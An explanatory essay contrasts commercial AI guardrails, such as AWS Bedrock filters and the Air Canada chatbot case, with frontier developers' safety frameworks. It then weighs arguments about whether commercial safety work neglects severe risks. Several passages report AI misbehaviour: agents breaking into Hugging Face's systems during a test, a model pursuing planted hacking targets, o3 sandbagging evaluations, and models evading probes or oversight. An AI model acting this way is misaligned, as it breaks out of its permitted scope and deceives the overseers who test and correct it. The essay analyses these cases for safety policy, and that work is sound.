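# How liability-driven AI guardrails differ from protections against severe AI risks

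## Guardrails, frontier safety frameworks and liability

An AI guardrail is software around an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or alters some of them. Businesses that build AI into their products buy guardrails or get them with the models they rent, and usually choose the settings themselves. A guardrail is liability-driven when a company chooses it mainly to avoid lawsuits, fines, contract claims or damage to its reputation.

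The companies that train the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for a different class of danger, called severe risks. These are risks of mass casualties, very large economic damage, or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Each framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what protections it will add if a model has one.

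People call both liability-driven guardrails and protections against severe AI risks "AI safety", and some of the software is similar. They differ in who pays for them and what the payer is trying to avoid.

### One message through a guardrail

A bank might run its customer-service chatbot on a language model rented through Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and switch on the guardrail product that AWS sells with it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives banking as one example use, since a bank may want to stop its chatbot from giving illegal investment advice. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the following happens when a customer types a question.

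1. The guardrail checks the question against every policy that the bank has switched on. A policy is one type of check, for instance for a banned topic or for personal data. The checks run side by side to save time.
2. If the question fails a check, the customer gets a refusal that the bank wrote in advance, and the service throws away any work the model has done.
3. If the question passes, the model's answer goes through the bank's policies in its turn.
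4. If the answer fails, the guardrail either replaces it with the refusal or redacts the sensitive parts, so that a person's name becomes the tag {NAME}. An answer that passes reaches the customer unchanged.

The bank can also set the guardrail to record what it finds without acting on it. AWS recommends this setting for testing a configuration before it reaches customers.

Some of these checks are simple, such as a word filter that looks for exact matches, which a company can use to keep competitors' names out of its chatbot's replies. Distinguishing a threatening message from a merely angry one takes a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The classifier assigns a confidence level to each result, and the company decides how much confidence is enough to block a message. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon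 Bedrock Guardrails*, the highest filter strength blocks even messages classified as harmful with low confidence.

That choice involves a trade-off between the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and false positives, which are harmless items that it flags as harmful. Suppose that the bank's customers send 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that the classifier detects 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 90 harmful messages and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the blocked messages are harmless, even though the classifier's rates sound fairly good. A stricter setting would catch some of the ten harmful messages that got through but annoy more customers, and a looser one would do the reverse. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in IBM's guide *What are AI guardrails?*, describe the same trade-off and advise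 companies to set the threshold to fit their own tolerance for risk, meaning risk to the company.

### Developers, deployers and the bill

The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is the company that builds the model into a product or workflow, here the bank. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs it. A guardrail supplier may be neither, since a product like AWS's works with text and image models from any developer.

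The developer pays to train and test the model and to build protections into it, while the deployer pays to use it. AWS charges the bank only for the guardrail policies it has switched on. If the guardrail blocks a question, the bank pays for that check but not for the model. If the guardrail blocks an answer, the bank pays for the checks on both the question and the answer, and for generating the answer. Every protection the deployer adds therefore raises its costs, and a deployer who counts only its own costs has little reason to add a check against a harm that would never cost it anything.

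Krantz and Jonker expect model providers to keep building guardrails into their products, but they think the businesses using AI will remain ultimately responsible for governing it. IBM sells AI governance software and so has a commercial interest in this view, though the law has so far given the view some support.

### How a failure costs the deployer money

Much of a deployer's exposure comes from tort law, the part of civil law under which people sue over harm that others have done to them. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, gives examples ranging from a punch in the face to medical malpractice. The most likely claims against a company with a chatbot are negligence, product liability and misrepresentation. In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability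 claim, they argue that a defective product caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but American law has moved away from that rule for faulty designs. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* dates the change to 1998, when the American Law Institute published guidance for judges that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence. Misrepresentation covers false or misleading statements that cause someone who relies on them to lose money.

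Companies can also lose money without committing a tort. Regulators can fine a company that mishandles personal data. A business customer can claim under its contract if the product does not do what the seller promised. Customers who read about an embarrassing failure can leave. Krantz and Jonker cite IBM's own figure for the average cost of a data breach in the United States in 2025, a record $10.22 million, which they attribute partly to steeper fines. The figure covers all breaches, whether or not they involve AI, but it suggests why companies buy filters for personal data. Companies can insure against some of these losses, subject to exclusions, which are clauses naming kinds of loss the policy does not cover.

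A small Canadian case shows several of these routes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the reply linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

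Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), turns on negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to prove five things:

- the company owed the claimant a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
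- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found all five. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

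The decision's importance is easy to overstate. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary (Sookman, 2024), treats it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. An employee represented Air Canada and offered hardly any evidence, so a company that produced its contract might do better. Still, the deployer bore the loss, and no software supplier was a party to the case. The publicity was probably worse for Air Canada than the trivial sum it had to pay, since the Washington Post had the story within four days.

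The case also suggests that such a company would want a guardrail that checks answers against its own policies. The chatbot's reply was polite and contained no personal data, so a filter for abuse or privacy would have let it through. AWS sells a check that compares a model's answer with a source document and flags statements the document does not support. If the source had been the airline's bereavement page, this check might have caught the error and saved Air Canada C$812 and some bad press.

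### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

The idea for the first frontier safety frameworks came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rather than from a lawsuit of this kind. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that in such a policy a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. METR wanted each policy to cover the limits, the protections, the tests, the response when a model passes a limit, and some way for outsiders to check whether the company is following the policy.

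A bank buying a guardrail for its chatbot faces none of the decisions that a model developer faces in METR's example of biological weapons. If tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, the developer must make sure, with very high reliability, that no user can get that help. It might do so by restricting use, monitoring it or training the model to refuse. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of those restrictions. A developer that cannot prevent the misuse must not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

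Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risks in four areas from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk, after protections, was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. OpenAI described its risk levels as speculative. Google DeepMind published a framework on May 17, 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) judged that these risks were still beyond the reach of the models of the day.

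Most of these documents use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them.

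Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments secured a shared commitment at a summit in Seoul from 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and China's Zhipu. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework stating which severe risks it considered intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if protections could not keep a risk below an intolerable level.

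Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists malware and illegal discrimination among its concerns, so parts of its framework read like the specification of a guardrail product. Most of the other frameworks exclude ordinary harms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for instance, leaves them to Google's other safety practices.

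It is doubtful that the frameworks bind companies much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Companies have since published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still fell short on independent audits and clear decision-making authority. METR had expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

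### The question in dispute

Deployers buy guardrails because courts, regulators and customers can make them pay for certain failures. But a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developer or the deployer, and the damages could exceed what either could pay. Lawyers call a company in that position judgment-proof, because damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. Does spending on liability-driven protection divert safety engineering from severe risks, support work on them, or leave a gap that only law can fill?

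People disagree about whether commercial safety work diverts effort from preventing severe harms, helps prevent them, or leaves a gap in protection. The 2026 essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety only as far as it is profitable. On this view, people and donors who add to commercially useful work mostly replace what companies would have done anyway, and could do more good elsewhere. Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools ordinary customers will pay for, especially tools for monitoring AI agents, also make far more powerful systems safer, because work on one kind of harm transfers to the other. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers do not bear the catastrophic risks they create, and will do too little about them until the law makes them pay.

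## Which harms each kind of protection covers

The table compares the filters in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the product in the bank example, with the risks that three leading developers name in their frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (the version published in April 2026).

| Harm | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
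|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, hate, sexual content | Filters | Outside the policy | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |
| Leaked personal data | Filter | Outside the policy | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |
| False or irrelevant answers | Checks against a source or a set of rules | Outside the policy | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | No category of its own | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One critical level, one lower level |
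| Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | No category of its own | No threshold | Under research | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Help with cyberattacks | No category of its own | No threshold | Two thresholds | One critical level |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | One exploratory level |
| AI that greatly speeds up research | None | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two critical levels |
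| A model that undermines human control | None | One threshold | Under research | One lower level |
| Theft of model weights | None | Security measures | Security measures | Security measures |

### What a guardrail product filters

AWS sorts harmful content into six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are messages written to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The deployer picks one of four filter strengths for each category. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "None" blocks nothing, "Low" blocks only content that the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, "Medium" also blocks content marked with medium confidence, and "High" also blocks content marked with low confidence.

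One message can fall into several categories. In AWS's example, the classifier marks a statement as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and insults with low confidence. A company that set its hate filter to None and its other filters to Low would let that statement through.

The other filters depend more on the deployer's business. The deployer describes its own banned topics. The personal data filter checks for items such as social security numbers, addresses and dates of birth, plus any pattern the deployer defines, such as the format of its account numbers. AWS's *Create your guardrail* also describes checking answers against logical rules, so that a shop's chatbot recommends only products in stock or a bank's financial advice complies with regulations. AWS requires a guardrail to contain at least one filter but does not specify which, so a guardrail could block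 only competitors' names.

Bedrock Guardrails does not check the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. AWS also lets deployers limit the check to the customer's own words, skipping the conversation history and any search results. This can keep a company from blocking its own material. But some prompt attacks are instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves, and a guardrail that skips the document will miss them.

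Rival products have similar lists. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with separate checks for prompt attacks and unsupported answers. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, prompt attacks, sensitive data and malicious links.

Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta lets anyone download, comes closer to the frontier frameworks. It uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Most of the categories in Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, cover familiar legal risks, such as defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property infringement, unqualified medical or legal advice, and various crimes. But one category covers indiscriminate weapons, including CBRN weapons. A company that installs Llama Guard to keep its chatbot from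 offending users can also get a weapons filter, though such filters may not stop a determined attacker.

### How a risk gets into a framework

OpenAI sets out its selection rules in some detail. Its definition of severe harm resembles the one in Anthropic's first policy: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

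- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition;
- the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is too minor to count as a severe AI risk, and so would be nearly everything that a bank buys a guardrail to prevent. The theft of a customer database can do serious damage, but criminals were stealing customer databases well before 2021.

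Developers can disagree about which risks meet the criteria. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it judged that the risk did not meet them, and now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules. Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and expects that the level may change substantially.

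### Weapons and cyberattacks

All three developers set a threshold near the point where a model gives real help to people without weapons expertise. Anthropic's threshold used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but now names only the first two. When a model crosses it, Anthropic's protections include classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, checks on who may bypass them, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and stronger security for the weights. OpenAI requires security controls during development of such a model and protections against misuse before release. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

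Anthropic and OpenAI have a further threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's applies if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need, to develop a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. If a model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has instead added a lower level, for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

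OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first of its models to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

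OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model broadly on September 3, 2026, but at first limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A Critical rating therefore slowed the release but did not prevent it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already preparing a new version of the framework.

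Google DeepMind also has a critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the previous version covered. Anthropic relies on its usage policy for harms outside the framework, so the missing threshold does not mean that customers may use its models for hacking.

### AI research and loss of control

Anthropic's list of dangers includes AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, but it could make the other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly. AI meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

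Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of AI systems grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because this growth compounds, at double the rate it is 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company says it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

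Anthropic plans mostly internal protections for this threshold. It aims to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and a public risk report with at least one outside reviewer.

OpenAI has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one, which triggers security controls, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model would reach the higher threshold, Critical, if, for instance, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development, as with its other Critical thresholds.

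The developers differ more in how they treat loss of control. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. The company expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind begins periodic assessments when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI is still researching how to measure several such abilities, including sabotaging safeguards and resisting shutdown. Meanwhile, it requires any model that crosses one of its other thresholds to have a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model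 acting against its developer's intentions.

### Security for the weights

All three frameworks cover the security of model weights. Google DeepMind's framework uses a security scale from RAND, an American research institute. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. These might include background checks and a 24-hour incident response team. It recommends level 3 when AI is substantially accelerating AI progress, and level 4 when AI can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams.

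Google DeepMind recommends only Level 2+ for a model that is good at hacking, although it acknowledges that states with large resources might want to steal one. It reasons that automated defences could help society adapt to the theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. Someone more worried about a stolen model might reasonably choose a higher level.

### Who decides how strict to be

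A bank can turn off a guardrail filter from a settings page, but not the protections a framework requires. Trusted customers can still get exemptions from those protections. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers, and OpenAI plans to give more cybersecurity defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities.

However, the developers write their own rules and can loosen them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for models that could help create new biological weapons, but "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers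 pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also considers rivals' weaker protections when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower levels but concludes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

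### Messages, models and the size of the loss

A guardrail screens the messages that pass through it, while a developer applying a framework assesses what a malicious user could do with a model. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and gives them the best available tools. A model can cross a framework's threshold before any customer has used it.

Protection against severe risks also has to start before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company isolates models during research, watches them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. A deployer's guardrail can help only after release. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. A deployer's guardrail could not have stopped them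 because no deployer was involved.

The losses are distributed differently too. Suppose a bank's chatbot makes 1,000 mistakes a year, each costing the bank $800, for a total of $800,000. The bank can tell from complaints whether a new filter helps. Now suppose the chatbot also has a one in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to a $200 billion disaster. The average annual cost to society is $2 million, more than the mistakes cost. But if the bank has only $1 billion to lose, its own share averages at most $10,000 a year. A bank considering only its own losses would spend its money on preventing the mistakes. It would also have no record of past disasters to help it judge whether its precautions against them were working.

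### A bank with every filter on High

The bank could set all six content categories to High, ban investment advice, mask personal data and check every answer against its own documents. This strict guardrail would probably block blunt requests for bomb-making instructions and many attempts to trick the chatbot into giving them.

It gives the bank no information about most of the risks in the frameworks:

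- If someone steals the model's weights from the developer, they can run the model on their own computers, and none of their messages will pass through the bank's guardrail.
- If the developer's staff use the same model to speed up AI research, that work happens on the developer's systems.
- If the model has learned to hide its intentions, its answers about mortgages may still be correct and polite, and the guardrail does not check its reasoning.
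- If a would-be attacker finds the bank's chatbot too strict, they can try another company that rents the same model and has set its filters to None.

An attacker might also split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. The guardrail could pass every one, particularly if the bank has chosen not to check the conversation history. OpenAI has tried to address this for Astra by improving its safeguards to better follow activity across conversations, and it monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. It can do this for people who use its own services, while a bank sees only what happens in its own chatbot.

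The bank's protection suits a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. The bank isn't careless for going without a laboratory test of whether the model can help make a virus, because it would have little use for one.

### Where the two kinds of protection overlap

The two kinds of protection overlap most on misuse. Someone trying to make a shop's chatbot swear and someone seeking help with a chemical weapon both need to get around a model's restrictions, and they may use the same tricks. A better detector of prompt attacks could therefore help stop both. Google DeepMind lists detecting such tricks among its possible protections, and AWS sells it as one of its six categories.

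Some protections against severe risks are guardrails. OpenAI's monitoring for Astra, which is meant to catch harmful actions by the model as well as by its users, uses classifiers to check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An ordinary content filter would be poorly suited to catching this behaviour, because the user's instructions could be legitimate. But a business that lets AI agents work on its computer systems might want the same kind of monitor for its own protection.

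Cohere's framework is also a mixed case. In METR's comparison of twelve companies, it was the only framework without biological or chemical weapons among its main threats. Besides the malware and illegal discrimination mentioned earlier, it lists child sexual exploitation and insecure computer code. It has no capability thresholds, but it covers the security of model weights.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, covers both kinds of harm. According to METR, its list includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as large-scale unlawful discrimination. NVIDIA also considers a model's intended use and autonomy along with its capabilities, so it could rate the same model as riskier when an agent uses it to run a company's computers than when a bank uses it to answer questions.

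## The view that commercial demand takes effort away from severe risks

Critics of commercial safety work think too many safety researchers and grants go to problems that bother paying customers. To make that case, they have to explain how people and funds that could have gone to severe risks end up elsewhere. Company spending on polite chatbots is not enough evidence, since much of that money would never have gone to severe risks anyway.

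### Paying for work that companies would do anyway

The 2026 essay on equilibrium treats safety as an investment. An AI company gains from a good reputation and from avoiding lawsuits and regulation, so it funds safety work until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

Suppose a company is considering four safety projects that cost $10 million each. The first would save it $30 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, the second $18 million, the third $13 million and the fourth $7 million. The same $10 million spent on capabilities would earn it $12 million. The company funds the first three safety projects and puts the rest of its money into capabilities.

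Now a charity pays for the first project and publishes the results, so the company drops that project from its own budget. The company spends the $10 million it saves on capabilities research, which earns more than the fourth safety project would. The same three safety projects get done as before, and the charity's $10 million has in effect gone to capabilities research. If the charity had instead paid for research on how to verify an AI treaty, which would earn the company nothing, its money would have added to the total amount of safety work.

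The essay's author applies the same reasoning to people who take safety jobs at AI companies, since the company would otherwise have hired someone else. But the author does not think such jobs are useless, because people who care about extreme risks may do the work better than people who only want good scores. The author also thinks the money freed for capabilities matters little, because companies' safety budgets are small. In the author's view, donors have not made this mistake on a large scale, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do anything relevant to extreme risks.

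*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* is more critical of safety jobs at the leading AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that lists such jobs, replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

The best reply to the marginal-dollar argument is that companies overlook profitable projects. Mawby and Landes (2026), in *AI safety needs startups*, note that people could pay online in the 1990s, but nobody built a really convenient payment service for software developers until Stripe in 2010. If our imaginary company had overlooked its third project, a charity or start-up that took it on would have made the company's models safer. Mawby and Landes add that releasing a safety product even six months sooner could matter a great deal if AI advances quickly.

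The argument is strongest for work that developers are already hiring people to do, and donors have good reason to ask what a developer would produce within a few months without their help. But the argument doesn't show that customers' spending reduces work on severe risks. In the example, the company funds safety projects only because it could be sued or lose contracts. Effort moves away from severe risks only if the charity would otherwise have spent its money on them.

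### Improving the scores that people can see

Critics also worry that developers focus on failures that buyers notice, such as a chatbot's insults, and on test scores they can advertise, and so put less effort into preventing dangers that buyers can't see.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured safety or just general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The score was the single weighted combination of test results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation.

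Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

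| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
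| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding biased guesses when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer could probably raise its scores on the first five benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one version of the BBQ test as a safety measure. Scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, and the test's makers had intended that version only for comparison.

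It's less clear that commercial demand is to blame. Ren and colleagues mention the argument that "alignment", the effort to make AI do what people want, has shrunk to "business alignment", meaning good performance on tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. The MT-Bench result fits that argument. But the three bias tests in the table, which cover the typical liability risk of discrimination, measured something distinct from general ability. People worried about extreme risks had also chosen poor measures. Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA to study how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, but neither test measured something distinct from general ability.

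A high correlation also doesn't make a safety technique worthless. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which penalises a model for being confidently wrong. Across language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it is a misleading way to compare them, but it can still show whether a technique makes a particular model better at judging its own uncertainty.

The models in the study are long out of date, and test scores have also become harder to trust. *AI safety has 12 months left* cites a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that OpenAI's o3 underperformed on some tests to avoid restrictions on its release. Developers have also begun to run more tests of how models behave when given a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's test with planted targets is closer to MACHIAVELLI than to TruthfulQA. But comparing Astra with one earlier model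 can't separate the effect of safety work from that of greater ability. Ren and colleagues used 26 models for this reason.

Fixing a visible failure could also hide a deeper one. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, used probes to reduce hallucinations, or made-up false statements. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire rewarded a model during training according to what the probes found. Critics fear that a model trained this way could learn to avoid triggering the probes while continuing to misbehave. They would rather use probes only to inspect finished models.

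*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends this kind of work. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn a reward, so if honesty is easier than fooling the probe, the model may become more honest. Researchers can also train a new probe afterwards. The post adds that probes are not yet reliable enough for a final check, so it is too early to rule out other uses for them.

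Goodfire reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. That is encouraging for hallucinations, which researchers can check against the facts. They can't look up whether a model is hiding a plan, so they might not notice if a probe for deception stopped working. Such a failure is plausible, but Goodfire's result does not show that it has happened.

### Calling product work protection against extreme risks

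A writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, describes what the writer calls "the projection problem". It begins with a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI far more capable than people:

1. The researcher decides that the most important task is to align such systems.
2. To make progress, the researcher starts by aligning the models available today.
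3. This means testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and monitoring their behaviour.
4. An AI company needs the same work done before it can sell its product, but the researcher and the donor still describe it as neglected work on extreme risks.

The writer compares this to charities that fear out-of-control self-driving cars and pay to make today's self-driving cars safer. The work would save lives but also help manufacturers sell more of them. Similarly, safer chatbots could bring in money for more powerful AI. In the discussion of *AI safety needs startups*, one of its authors answered a similar worry by saying that money and appeals to national security, rather than reassurance from alignment research, drive the race between AI companies.

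The writer also thinks that alarming behaviour in tests of current models proves little, because models that change their answers when a prompt changes slightly can hardly carry out long deceptions. The Hugging Face incident and GPT-5.6 Sol's pursuit of planted targets have weakened this argument. A monitor that stops such behaviour helps customers and reduces a severe risk.

The complaint about funding is more convincing. A donor who wants to reduce severe risks should ask which risk a project reduces and why customers won't pay for it. But the writer gives no count of misdirected grants and says the criticism does not apply to all AI safety research.

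Loose labels can mislead people in the other direction too. *AI safety has 12 months left* says that safety "lost the market" because users revolted against preachy models. One commenter objected that the post uses "safety" to mean several things. People may dislike a chatbot that lectures them and still want its developer to protect the model's weights.

### The pressure on start-ups founded for safety

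A start-up needs customers or investors to survive. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?*, Woods advises founders to try a non-profit first. A non-profit has to please its funders, but they usually also want to improve the world. Customers, in her view, mostly want to solve their own immediate problems.

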